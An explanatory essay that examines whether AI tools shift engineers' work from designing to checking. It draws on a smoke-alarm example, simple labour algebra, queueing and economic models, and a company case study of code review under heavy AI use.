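# Does AI shift engineers' work from designing to checking? Evidence from software, chips and physical products

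## The claim, and how engineering work divides into designing and checking

Engineering design turns a need into a description that somebody can build from, such as a program, a chip layout, a circuit-board drawing, or the shape of a bracket or bridge. Engineers both draw up the design and check whether it will do what it should. They check it by reading it over, simulating it, testing a sample or proving something about it mathematically. AI tools now write a good deal of new software, and similar tools are appearing for chips, circuit boards and mechanical parts. These tools produce a *first attempt*, a candidate design that nobody has checked yet.

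Many engineers, investors and economists conclude from this that if first attempts become easy to produce, engineers will spend their days checking designs instead of making them. They may be right, but the conclusion combines several claims, some of which could be true without the others. "Checking" also covers jobs that different people do at different points in a project, so it helps to follow one product all the way through.

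### A smoke alarm, from requirements to sign-off

A battery-powered smoke alarm is a fairly simple electronic product: a smoke sensor, a small processor, a sounder, a battery and a plastic case.

The work starts with a *specification*, the written requirements that the design must meet. Somebody asks customers and colleagues what they need and turns the answers into numbers. Altium, which sells circuit-board design software, lists battery lifetime among the requirements to settle at this stage, and warns that missing one simple requirement can lead to an extensive redesign. Much of a smoke alarm's specification comes from outside the company. The American standard, UL 217, now includes a test with flaming polyurethane foam (the stuffing of modern sofas) and, as UL Solutions explains, a test with cooking smoke, which the alarm must ignore.

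Engineers then design the device. They choose the sensor, draw the circuit, write the program that runs on the processor and shape the case, building prototypes as they go. Embedded Artistry, a reference site for makers of such devices, describes "looks-like" prototypes with nothing working inside and "works-like" ones that are often too big for the case. Engineers do little or no testing at this stage.

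*Verification* is the work of finding out whether the candidate meets its specification. NASA's systems engineering handbook lists four methods, and a smoke alarm can use all of them:

- Analysis: an engineer calculates the battery life from the current that the circuit draws.
- Inspection: somebody looks at the unit to see that the right label is on the back.
- Demonstration: somebody presses the "hush" button and the alarm goes quiet.
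- Test: technicians expose the alarm to measured amounts of smoke and record when it sounds. Testing uses more resources than any of the other methods.

The people who develop a product often verify it themselves, alongside quality-assurance staff. Even a small sensor can involve a lot of measurement. One ready-made smoke-detector circuit from the chip company Analog Devices came with more than 1,000 sets of smoke data from certified facilities, according to Electronic Specifier's *UL 217 verified smoke detector reference design*.

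Before full manufacture, the factory makes trial batches, usually three. The industry calls these engineering, design and production "validation" tests, though much of the work is verification in the sense above. NASA separates qualification, which engineers do once per design, from acceptance, a smaller set of checks on every unit that leaves the production line. Acceptance work grows with the number of units sold, so a tool that drafts circuits faster doesn't affect it.

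The last step is *sign-off*, in which a responsible person or body formally accepts the design. A licensed engineer may sign off on a bridge. An outside laboratory signs off on smoke alarms, and the manufacturer pays for the tests, according to *New Smoke Alarms Are Better at Detecting Fires but Still Beep for Bacon*, from NIST, the US government's measurement institute. Acceptance can lapse. When the UL 217 standard changed, Intertek, one of these laboratories, had to review its old reports against the new text and withdraw any that had not been updated in time.

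### Passing the test and still beeping at bacon

*Validation* means checking whether the requirements describe what people need, which verification does not establish. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the difference as two questions, quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*: "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

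Smoke alarms, for example, can do well on the first and badly on the second. In the UL 217 cooking test, a laboratory broils two standard hamburger patties 10 feet from the alarm, and the alarm passes if it stays silent. Mensch, Veley and Cleary (2024), in *Performance of New Smoke Alarms and Aerosol Measurements*, mounted four models that had passed and six older ones on the ceiling of a mock kitchen and ran 120 tests covering ten kinds of ordinary cooking. With the range hood off, the new alarms sounded in 83% of the bacon tests, 71% of the fried-hamburger tests and half of the dark-toast tests. Across all the foods, they sounded in 31% of hood-off tests, compared with 43% for older alarms that sense smoke with a weak radioactive source and 12% for older ones that use light. Even broiled hamburgers set the new models off 46% of the time, in a room much smaller than the standard's and with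 the alarms closer to the stove, as they are in many real kitchens.

This matters because people who are tired of false alarms disable their alarms. According to an older report from the CPSC, the US consumer safety regulator, as many as 20% of installed alarms had been disabled. More recent figures cited by UL Standards & Engagement show that alarms failed to operate in 16% of the home fires from 2018 to 2022 where they were present, and that 35% of the alarms that failed had missing or disconnected batteries. The figures don't show how many of those batteries were removed or disconnected because cooking had set off the alarm.

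NIST's researchers think the standard, UL 217, is working. It forced alarms to become more sensitive to fires, and its hamburger test seems to have stopped false alarms from getting worse, as intended. But the alarms still fall short of what households want, which is an alarm they can live with. Finding this shortfall required frying bacon, because repeating the hamburger test would never have revealed it. An AI tool with UL 217 as its target could produce an alarm that meets every clause but that people still take down and disable.

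### Four propositions

The claim that AI turns designers into checkers contains at least four propositions:

1. First attempts cost less.
2. First attempts need less skill.
3. Checking takes a larger share of human work.
4. Checking takes more human hours.

People often cite evidence for one as if it supported the others. The third and fourth are the easiest to confuse, so here are some invented figures for a team's workload.

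| Situation | Design hours | Checking hours | Checking share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, one product | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Drafting gets cheaper, checking stays the same | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| Drafting gets much cheaper, checking a little cheaper | 20 | 30 | 60% |
| Both halve, and the team makes three products | 90 | 60 | 40% |

An engineer who says that review now fills most of the working day could be doing 40 hours of it or 30, so the remark supports the third proposition and leaves the fourth open. The last row is the reverse case: the team does half as much checking again as before, and the share hasn't moved. (A fuller formula for human hours also has to count the attempts that fail and come back.)

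Evidence that design now takes less work can mislead too. In Naval's podcast episode *Vibe Coding Hardware* (2026), Blake Scholl, who runs the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, describes the design of turbine blades. A blade has one shape when cold and another when hot, and converting between them used to take an engineer a day, for one blade and one piece of the analysis. A jet engine has about a thousand blades. Boom's staff have now built software, with AI help, that shows the aerodynamic and structural results as soon as somebody changes the geometry, and Scholl says two engineers can design a whole engine. If his account is accurate, it strongly supports the first proposition, but it gives little support to the second, because the two people are still engineers. It arguably counts against the third, because analysis is one of NASA's four methods of verification, so part of the checking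 at Boom seems to take less work now, as the design does.

There are better cases for the second proposition. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI and the 'skinny hamburger, fat bun' problem*, describes a product designer at Yahoo who prompted a model directly and, in an engineer's view, produced a working software interface without the usual build phase. Needing less skill for a first attempt needn't mean needing less skill overall. Adam Grosser of MIT's Mobility Initiative makes this point about mechanical design in *The Intelligent Workflow* (2025), saying that chat interfaces help junior engineers model parts but can also hide the tolerances and manufacturing limits that determine whether a part is any good.

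Elapsed time is a poor measure of labour unless we also know how many people worked and for how long. Yahoo Finance's product chief told Lichtenberg that development cycles that used to run for two weeks now run for 24 hours, but that doesn't tell us how much labour each cycle took. In hardware, Memfault, which sells software for monitoring devices, gives rough durations of 12 weeks for the prototype stage and 8 weeks for each of the three trial builds. Two-thirds of those 36 weeks come after the prototype, but that doesn't mean two-thirds of the labour does, because some of the time is spent waiting for parts or for a test chamber to finish its run. A six-week test that needs a technician for an hour a week takes less labour than a review that occupies eight senior engineers for a morning.

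### Who makes the claim, and on what basis

In software, the claim comes mostly from people describing their own work. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave an early version in a June 2025 talk. In Latent Space's summary, AI generates, a human verifies, and the aim is to make that loop as fast as possible. By April 2026, the developer Simon Willison was listing "The bottleneck has moved to testing" among his *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*. The developer behind Adventures in Nodeland likewise says, "My bottleneck is now review, not coding." These reports from heavy users are useful, but they describe where work piles up, and a bottleneck can form without anyone's total hours rising.

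Fewer such accounts come from hardware. The investor Naval Ravikant said "Humans are becoming verifiers" on the podcast where Scholl discussed turbine blades. Another guest, Max Hodak, said that AI had not yet come to mechanical parts and circuit-board layouts, though he expected it to within the year. In *AI in Engineering*, a page from the chip-design software vendor Synopsys, AMD's Brian Amick says that AI often produces solutions much faster but that engineers must be able to judge whether they are good. Grosser's paper draws on a broader base, a year of interviews with engineers, founders and academics, and concludes that engineering is moving from making artifacts to "constraint definition, verification, and judgment". Interviews like these help identify mechanisms but are a poor way to measure their size.

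The most general version of the claim is an economic theory, set out in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026). In its model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. As the gap widens, human checking capacity becomes the limit on growth. This conclusion follows fairly directly if verification costs do fall that slowly, but whether they do in a given field of engineering is an empirical question. Matthias Fahn and Jie Gong make a similar argument about professional work in general in *The Verification Shift* (2026), a short note from the Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation. They offer no data, but they add that the checking falls to experienced staff, the scarcest people in a firm.

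The experience of software engineers may not carry over to physical products. *Engineering as Code* (2026) points out that programmers have source code, a text that machines can check for many kinds of error within seconds, and that physical engineering has no equivalent.

### The rival view: effort moves to deciding what to build

Some people accept that first attempts are getting easier to produce, but expect the effort to move to the start of the project rather than to checking. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known account of this view in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They divide software work into three layers. *Decide* covers framing the problem, planning and writing the specification. *Execute* covers design and coding. *Deliver* covers testing, verification,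 integration, maintenance and being accountable for the result. The layers are kinds of work rather than phases, so an engineer may move between all three in an afternoon.

On this account, AI shrinks the middle layer, execution, which was never that large a share of the work. The essay cites a 2019 review in which coding took between 9% and 61% of developers' time, depending on the study. In his 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan puts execution at perhaps a third of the work and says the other two layers are "arguably expanding". He and Kapoor argue that the decide layer is hard to automate because it depends on users' needs, the market, an organisation's priorities and sometimes regulation. Once a firm can hand a decision to AI, its competitors can too, so the decisions that matter become higher-level ones.

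Fred Brooks made this argument 40 years ago in *No Silver Bullet*, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite. He wrote that much of the difficulty of software lies in specifying what it should do, and that better tools cannot remove it. In *Software Engineering is dead (again)*, the blogger fffej draws a similar lesson from outsourcing. Cheap offshore programmers have been available since the nineties, but the profession survived because nobody can write a complete contract for a program without first solving most of the problem. With a cheaper contractor, specification "just becomes more of the job". Karpathy has moved some way toward this view. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes him saying that he is becoming the bottleneck in knowing what to build and why. In chip design, *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (2025) treats the human as the source of design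 intent, involved from the earliest stages and not just as a reviewer.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best figure comes from a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, where AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. Something other than typing is clearly holding releases back, but the figure can't show whether it is deciding or checking. Lines of code are also a poor measure of the number of first attempts, since an agent may just write more lines for the same task.

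AI could instead shrink the decide layer. The Yahoo Finance chief told Lichtenberg that his teams used to spend so long on deciding because engineers' time was precious. When building takes little of that time, a team can skip the careful specification, build five versions and see which one people like. He regards this as a danger. He also named delivery, including review, as the major bottleneck, which is closer to the original claim than to its rival.

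Narayanan's position is also mixed. His keynote describes effort moving from building to evaluating, which resembles the checking claim, but his "evaluating" includes working out where a field ought to go. That is closer to validation or specification. Designing and checking also overlap in everyday programming. Guillermo Rauch, another guest on Naval's podcast, wants engineers to be able to sign off code they have not read line by line, based on tests, simulations and proofs they wrote themselves. Writing such a test means stating precisely what the program must do, which is specification, while running it is verification. A survey that records only "time spent on testing" will count both as checking.

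## The arithmetic of cheaper first attempts

When a design fails its check, somebody has to produce another one, and the hours spent on the failed attempt are lost. First attempts that are quick to produce can therefore still take a lot of work overall if they often fail or take a long time to check. Simple algebra shows how bad AI's attempts have to be before they stop saving work.

### Hours per accepted design

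Let *g* be the human hours needed to produce one attempt, *v* the human hours needed to check it, and *p* the chance that it passes. In the simplest model, attempts are independent, so a failure doesn't change the odds for the next one. An engineer in this model also checks each attempt once, in full, and the check is always right.

Every design needs a first attempt. The chance of needing a second is 1 − *p*, the chance of needing a third is (1 − *p*)², and so on, which adds up to an average of 1/*p* attempts. Each costs *g* + *v* hours, so the human hours per accepted design are:

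*H* = (*g* + *v*) / *p*

Checking accounts for *v*/*p* of those hours, so its share is *v*/(*g* + *v*), which does not depend on the pass rate. If a team's timesheets showed that review fills 87% of the week, a reader could not tell from that figure whether the AI's designs are any good.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula in an economic model of how firms divide work between people and AI. The formula divides the time a worker needs to prompt the AI and check one result by the chance of success. For a task that stands alone, the firm uses AI if that comes to less time than doing the task by hand.

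Here are four invented cases:

| Case | *g* | *v* | *p* | Total hours, *H* | Checking hours | Checking share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 40 | 0.8 | 125 | 50 | 40% |
| Cheap attempts | 6 | 40 | 0.5 | 92 | 80 | 87% |
| Cheap but unfamiliar, worse attempts | 6 | 55 | 0.4 | 152.5 | 137.5 | 90% |
| Cheap attempts, automated checks | 6 | 8 | 0.5 | 28 | 16 | 57% |

The checking share rises in every AI case, but checking hours can rise or fall. With automated checks, the share rises from 40% to 57% while checking hours fall by two-thirds. With faster attempts alone, the team saves 33 hours per design but does 30 more hours of checking, so a manager could accurately report a saving and a reviewer a heavier workload. With unfamiliar attempts, which take longer to understand and fail more often, AI makes the whole job slower.

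Total hours match the old figure when 46/*p* = 125, which gives a pass rate of about 0.37. The team therefore saves time overall even if the AI's attempts fail nearly two times in three. But each check still takes 40 hours, so the team spends more time checking unless the AI's attempts pass at least as often as the old ones did, 80% of the time.

Once drafting takes six hours, making it faster saves little more time. Cutting drafting time to zero would reduce the total from 92 hours to 80, while raising the pass rate from 0.5 to 0.8 instead would reduce it to 57.5.

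### Relaxing the assumptions

The independence assumption can make AI look better than it is. Suppose the 50% pass rate is an average, and half the designs pass 90% of the time while the other half pass only 10% of the time. A team that keeps retrying then needs 5.6 attempts on average, which raises the total from 92 hours to 256. It would do better to try AI once and go back to the old method after a failure. That takes 108.5 hours on average, a little less than the old method's 125, assuming the designs AI often fails on are no harder than usual for people. Much of the benefit therefore depends on knowing when to stop retrying. In practice, engineers repair a failed attempt more often than they start again, so later attempts take less time, both with and without AI.

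Assuming a full check every time overstates how much checking AI adds, because reviewers can reject many bad designs early. If they reject a faulty design after 10 hours, checking time per accepted design rises from 42.5 hours before AI to 50 hours with it, instead of from 50 to 80.

Checkers also make mistakes, and when more of the attempts are bad, the same error rate leaves a larger share of faulty designs among those accepted. Suppose a check misses 5% of faulty designs. At the old pass rate of 0.8, about 1.2% of accepted designs are faulty. At 0.5 the figure is 4.8%, about four times as many, even though the checkers are just as careful. If only one attempt in 20 is good, nearly half of the accepted designs are faulty. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) prove a related result in *NOVA* about AI systems that search for new knowledge. As the easy discoveries run out, good candidates become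 rarer, and a checker with a small, fixed error rate can admit more invalid results than genuine ones.

One check can also cover several steps. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps that take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time. AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If each step is handled separately, the first two are quicker by hand, and the best arrangement takes 35.4 units. But if AI does all three and a person checks only the final output, each try takes 4 units. About a quarter of the tries succeed, so the total averages 15.6 units.

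This works because, in their model, checking the end result takes no longer than checking the last step alone and also catches any earlier errors. That is a strong assumption for engineering. Exposing a finished smoke alarm to smoke would reveal a badly placed sensor, but not a circuit that will drain the battery in two years.

*H* is the figure for one design, and a firm may decide to make more. With faster attempts, making 36% more designs would cancel the saving in total hours. With automated checks, the firm could make three times as many designs and still do slightly less checking than before. A team that builds and fully checks five versions of a product to keep the best one would spend 140 hours even with automated checks, more than the 125 it used to spend on one. How many more designs a firm makes depends on demand. A software company can probably find uses for more features, but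 a highway authority is unlikely to order three times as many bridges because the drawings got cheaper.

### How a queue forms, and four ways out

In the arithmetic so far, people could move freely between drafting and checking. Suppose instead that a firm has three designers who only draft and two checkers who only check, each working 40 hours a week. Before AI, the designers produce two attempts a week and the checkers check two, of which 1.6 pass on average.

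Now the designers get an AI tool that makes drafting ten times faster, so they can produce 20 attempts a week. The two checkers still get through only two a week between them. The pile of unchecked designs grows by 18 a week, and each week's growth would take the checkers nine weeks to clear. Only half the attempts pass now, so the firm completes one accepted design a week, down from 1.6.

If all five people could do both jobs, they would finish 2.2 designs a week, and more than four of them would be checking at any given time. Engineers at this firm would mostly become checkers. Output would rise because the designers moved to checking, so the gain depends on whether they are competent to check.

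Delays start well before checkers are fully occupied, because work arrives unevenly. In the simplest textbook queue, with one checker and random arrivals, the average time from submission to result is the average checking time divided by the fraction of the checker's time that is free. If a check takes 40 hours on average, results come back after an average of 200 working hours when the checker is busy 80% of the time, and 800 when the checker is busy 95% of the time.

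The most direct solution is to hire more checkers. The firm above would need 20 to keep up with its three designers. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) builds a theory of code review from software developers' public comments. It quotes one developer who says that reviewing capacity grows "linearly with headcount", while AI multiplies each developer's output.

Automated checks help more. If they cut the human part of a check from 40 hours to 8, the same two checkers can handle 10 attempts a week and accept five. That is three times the old output, but still only half of what the designers can send them.

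The firm could also submit fewer attempts by improving each one first. A designer who spends 20 hours improving an AI draft, restoring the pass rate to 0.8, brings the total to 82.5 hours per accepted design, compared with 92 when drafts go straight to review. Software can also help sort submissions before a person reviews them. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) analysed 33,707 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) written by AI agents. A simple model used features such as file types and the size of the change to identify the requests likely to take the most effort to review. The 20% it ranked highest would include 69% of these high-effort requests, so maintainers could reject the worst ones early.

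The last option is to release designs unchecked, or to check them less. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows how a firm can drift into this without anyone deciding that quality matters less. In its mathematical model, each hour of review makes every other task in the queue wait longer. When the queue is long, the delay from another review outweighs its benefit, so reviewers check fewer of the AI's outputs.

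Real firms mix these responses. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), the share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the study period, the company started approving some changes automatically. Whether those approvals count as automated checking or unchecked release depends on how much the AI reviewer catches.

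### When the slowest task sets the pace

Economists have a general version of the checking bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model an economy in which every task is essential and more of one task can't fully make up for a shortage of another. They call the scarce tasks "weak links". For one convenient setting of their formula and two tasks, output is:

*Y* = 1 / (1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂)

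If *Y*₁ becomes infinite, output only rises to *Y*₂. The hours formula works the same way. An engineer who drafts an attempt in 60 hours and checks it in 40 completes one every 100 hours. Making drafting ten times faster makes the engineer 2.2 times faster overall, and making it instantaneous only raises that to 2.5.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had kept using machines only for the tasks they had automated by 1950, even as the machines improved, 87% of the growth since then in total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital together) would not have happened. The figure is rough because they used ChatGPT's Deep Research to work out which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". But the same mechanism applies to design work, where making drafts even easier to produce improves a task machines already do, while automating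 the checks gives them a new one.

These models also allow for rapid progress. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI follows historical patterns, but it explodes around 2060 if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and others in which growth can explode even while bottlenecks remain, if automation advances fast enough.

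They also don't imply that checking is the weak link. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive. He argues that this is because computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. The human task in this example is deciding what to do, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view at least as well as it fits the claim about checking.

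Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, reach a different conclusion by looking at quality. In their model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks. When a machine takes one over, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, calls this the "focus mechanism" and gives the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and can spend more time on difficult diagnoses.

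In engineering, this would mean that engineers spend more hours checking because it has become a better use of their time, even if AI's designs are no worse than human ones. Their total hours would stay the same and the product would improve. If checkers are overloaded, each design gets less attention. Review hours per design, rather than total review hours, would help to distinguish the two cases. At the company that cut back human review, the remaining human reviews became less thorough, which looks much more like overload.

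Gans writes that firms may respond to automation by employing fewer people to do the remaining work. The effect on jobs depends partly on whether lower prices and better quality bring in enough new customers. He and Goldfarb also find that automating one task changes how much a firm gains from automating the next, so firms may adopt tools in bundles. For example, a company might get little from AI drafting until it also buys automated checks, and then change a lot at once.

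### Why unchecked work might spread

Catalini and colleagues do name a weak link, human verification, and they expect it to get tighter over time. Their argument compares two costs.

The cost of automating a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge. This knowledge includes public knowledge and the firm's own records. If computing power doubles, the cost halves. Firms automate a task once this cost falls below a human wage.

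The cost of verifying a task is the checker's wage multiplied by the feedback delay and divided by the checker's experience. The feedback delay is the time before anyone can tell whether the result was right. It might be milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling and years for a venture capital investment. Experienced people can often predict the outcome without waiting, but they are also paid more. If wages rise faster than experience, using better experts makes verification more expensive. Each task has a verification budget, the most anyone will pay to check it.

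These two thresholds create four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, but not from right to left. Some of them therefore land in the runaway risk zone, where AI can do the work but checking it costs too much. Catalini and colleagues summarise the problem as a "measurability gap", the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to verify. They acknowledge that this can understate the danger. For example, if 60% of tasks are cheap to automate, 50% are affordable to verify and only 20% are both, the gap is 10 percentage points, but 40% of all tasks are in the runaway risk zone.

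A firm would release work from that zone mostly because it keeps the revenue and shares the harm with other people. Suppose a check costs 4,000 dollars and prevents 10,000 dollars of expected damage. The check is worthwhile for society, but a firm that would have to pay for 30% of the damage saves only 3,000 dollars by checking, so it skips the check. If the law made it pay for half, it would save 5,000 dollars and do the check. Checking also produces tools and precedents that help other firms, and the firm doesn't collect that benefit either.

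Competition makes this worse if buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, because they will then choose the cheaper, unchecked version. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules and compulsory insurance to make firms willing to spend more on checks. They still expect that firms will have to check samples rather than all of the work, because the supply of experts can't grow as fast as the supply of AI.

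### Does checking have to take human time?

The argument that the gap keeps widening depends on verification staying tied to human time, which is partly true by definition. In the model, verification includes only the checks that machines can't perform. Once a machine can perform a check, that check counts as ordinary execution. The paper's example is a unit test, a small program that tests one piece of another program.

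That definition is legitimate, but it hides the change that matters most for engineers' hours. Between the second and last rows of the table of cases, checking falls from 40 hours to 8, which cuts total work from 92 hours to 28. Catalini and colleagues would class the 32 hours no longer spent on checking as newly automated execution and the remaining 8 as verification. Both descriptions are accurate, but only measurement can show how many hours of checking remain in a particular field.

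Their verification cost multiplies the wage by the whole feedback delay, including time when nobody is working, because the checker is responsible for any error that hasn't come to light yet. The six-week test from earlier needs a technician for an hour a week, so its *v* is six hours, but in their model it costs six weeks of wages, less whatever experience saves. That may be a reasonable way to price risk, but a high verification cost in this model doesn't mean that engineers spend a lot of time checking.

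And the gap has to widen only if feedback delays stay long. Catalini and colleagues accept that better monitoring can shorten them, and they describe an "easy verification" regime, including mathematical proofs and protein folding, in which people can check an answer without understanding how the AI found it. They also consider letting AI do the checking, at a cost that falls as computing power grows, but call this an illusion because an AI checker may share the designer's blind spots. This objection concerns the quality of AI checks and doesn't settle how many human hours they would save. So their model gives good reasons to worry about releasing unchecked work but doesn't establish that checking hours must rise.

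How long checking takes compared with doing the work depends on the task. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, notes that a sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

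Some of Wei's examples overstate how easy it is to check work. He writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly. A layperson can see that the photos load, but not whether the site leaks passwords or will crash when ten million people log in. In engineering, a quick check often tests only normal use, and the expensive failures happen under other conditions.

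His more useful point is that preparation can reduce the work of checking. With an answer key, anybody can mark a maths competition, and with enough good tests, a programmer can check a solution without reading it line by line. The time spent on preparation also belongs in the total. In the table of cases, automated checks save 64 hours per accepted design. If the team needs 320 hours to write them, it recovers that time after five designs that can use the same checks, but a team that makes one unusual product may never recover it.

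Wei also argues that AI learns fastest where checking is easy, because a training process can try many solutions and score each one. He lists five conditions that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked. The UL 217 hamburger test gives a clear pass or fail but, as the bacon example showed, it doesn't track real quality very closely.

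If Wei is right, *p* and *v* are linked, because pass rates will rise soonest in fields where checks are already quick and reliable. Those fields will save hours both because fewer attempts fail and because each check takes less time. Where each attempt needs a week in a test chamber, AI has fewer results to learn from, and its attempts may keep failing where each failure wastes the most time.

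## Software: what happened to code review

Software offers more evidence than any other kind of engineering on whether AI shifts work to checking, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools log nearly everything they do. But the logs record how many reviews are done but not how long they take, so there is less evidence on the hours people spend checking than there appears to be.

### From author to merge

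Suppose a programmer at an online shop has to add discount codes. She works on a *branch*, a separate copy of the shop's code, so her unfinished work doesn't affect anyone else. She saves her work in steps called *commits* and opens a pull request when she thinks it is ready. A server builds the program with her changes and runs the *test suite*, a collection of small programs that check how the code behaves. One or more colleagues read the changed lines and comment on them, she revises, and they look again. An authorized colleague then merges the change into the shared code or rejects it. If it is merged, customers get it in the next *release*, which may include many other changes.

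Tests and reviewers catch different faults. A test might check that a 10% discount reduces a $50 order to $45, while older tests check that refunds and card payments still work. These tests can run in minutes, take no human time to repeat, and are good at catching changes that break existing features. They can't catch a fault that nobody thought to test for, though machine-checked proofs can go further. Tests can also be wrong. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites an OpenAI audit of 138 problems from a well-known programming benchmark that one leading model had failed to solve consistently. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for 59% of them.

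A reviewer might notice that a customer can use the same discount code twice, that the shop already has a routine for rounding prices, or that the marketing department wanted something else. Catching the last of these is validation, which no test of the code will do. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) point out in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* that review also spreads knowledge of the code around a team and makes more than one person responsible for it. But reviewers get tired, and some approve a change after a glance.

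### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company emailed its engineers, telling them to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company would measure productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month, and it paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. It also gave outside researchers its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The resulting study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, is the most detailed account so far of what happens to code review when a whole company adopts AI.

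The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for changes among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. They didn't simply compare users with non-users because the early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. If a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 26 while those colleagues went from 20 to 22, the estimated effect would be 18% rather than 30%. This method removes the effects of lasting differences between people and of anything that affected the whole company at once. It can't rule out that some developers took up AI in the same month that they decided to work differently.

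The email itself changed very little. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and developers who used it more gained more, so by April 2026 the estimated gain was about 1.5-fold. Across the company, pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the email. Part of that rise happened in early 2026 for all developers at once. The researchers can't tell how much of that part came from AI, so they put AI's overall effect between 1.5-fold and 2.09-fold.

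The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the engineers mostly weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces, as engineers with a pull request target might. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in output. These figures don't show that the added code was useful. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the estimated increase was 12%, which can't be statistically distinguished from zero.

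### More reviews, and thinner ones

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company handled this mostly by shifting to AI review, as described earlier, and AI review overtook human review within months of the email. The remaining human reviews also changed in character.

| | Before the target | Spring 2026 |
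|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that humans approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Commented reviews per month by the median reviewer | about 3 | about 3 |

The median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, so most of the extra load went there.

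Human checking fell per pull request but probably rose in total. The share of pull requests with a commented review fell by nearly half, but there were about three times as many pull requests, so the number of commented reviews probably rose by about two-thirds (3.1 × 21/39 ≈ 1.7). Most of that increase reflects growth in the workforce, because the figures imply that the company had about 50% more active developers by the end.

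These figures are all counts. The study also measured elapsed time, but not how long anyone spent reviewing. After the target, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew slightly more comments but went through no more rounds of revision. A slower merge could mean that the reviewer worked harder, or that the request waited while the reviewer did something else.

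Changes that received careful review took longer to merge, and their merge times had not fully recovered by 2026. Before volume rose sharply, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a commented review took at least about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall figure recovered because more changes skipped this kind of review.

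### Dispensable reviews or hidden faults

The researchers checked whether less human scrutiny per change let more faults through by looking at *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, and later bug fixes. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. In the week after merging an AI-written change, engineers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than just fixing more bugs.

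Much of the human review may have been unnecessary. Even before the target, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment, and such approvals usually don't change the code, though the prospect of review may still make authors more careful. That argument doesn't apply to reviews with comments, whose share also fell sharply. AI reviewers may have caught what those reviews would have caught, in which case the company still needed the checks but didn't need people to do them.

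The faults also may not have surfaced yet. AI-written changes rose from almost none to about 90% of all changes, most steeply after November 2025, so much of the AI-written code was less than six months old when the data ended. The bug-fix test counts only fixes made by the original author within one or two weeks. Code that is merely hard to modify may cause trouble for other engineers years later.

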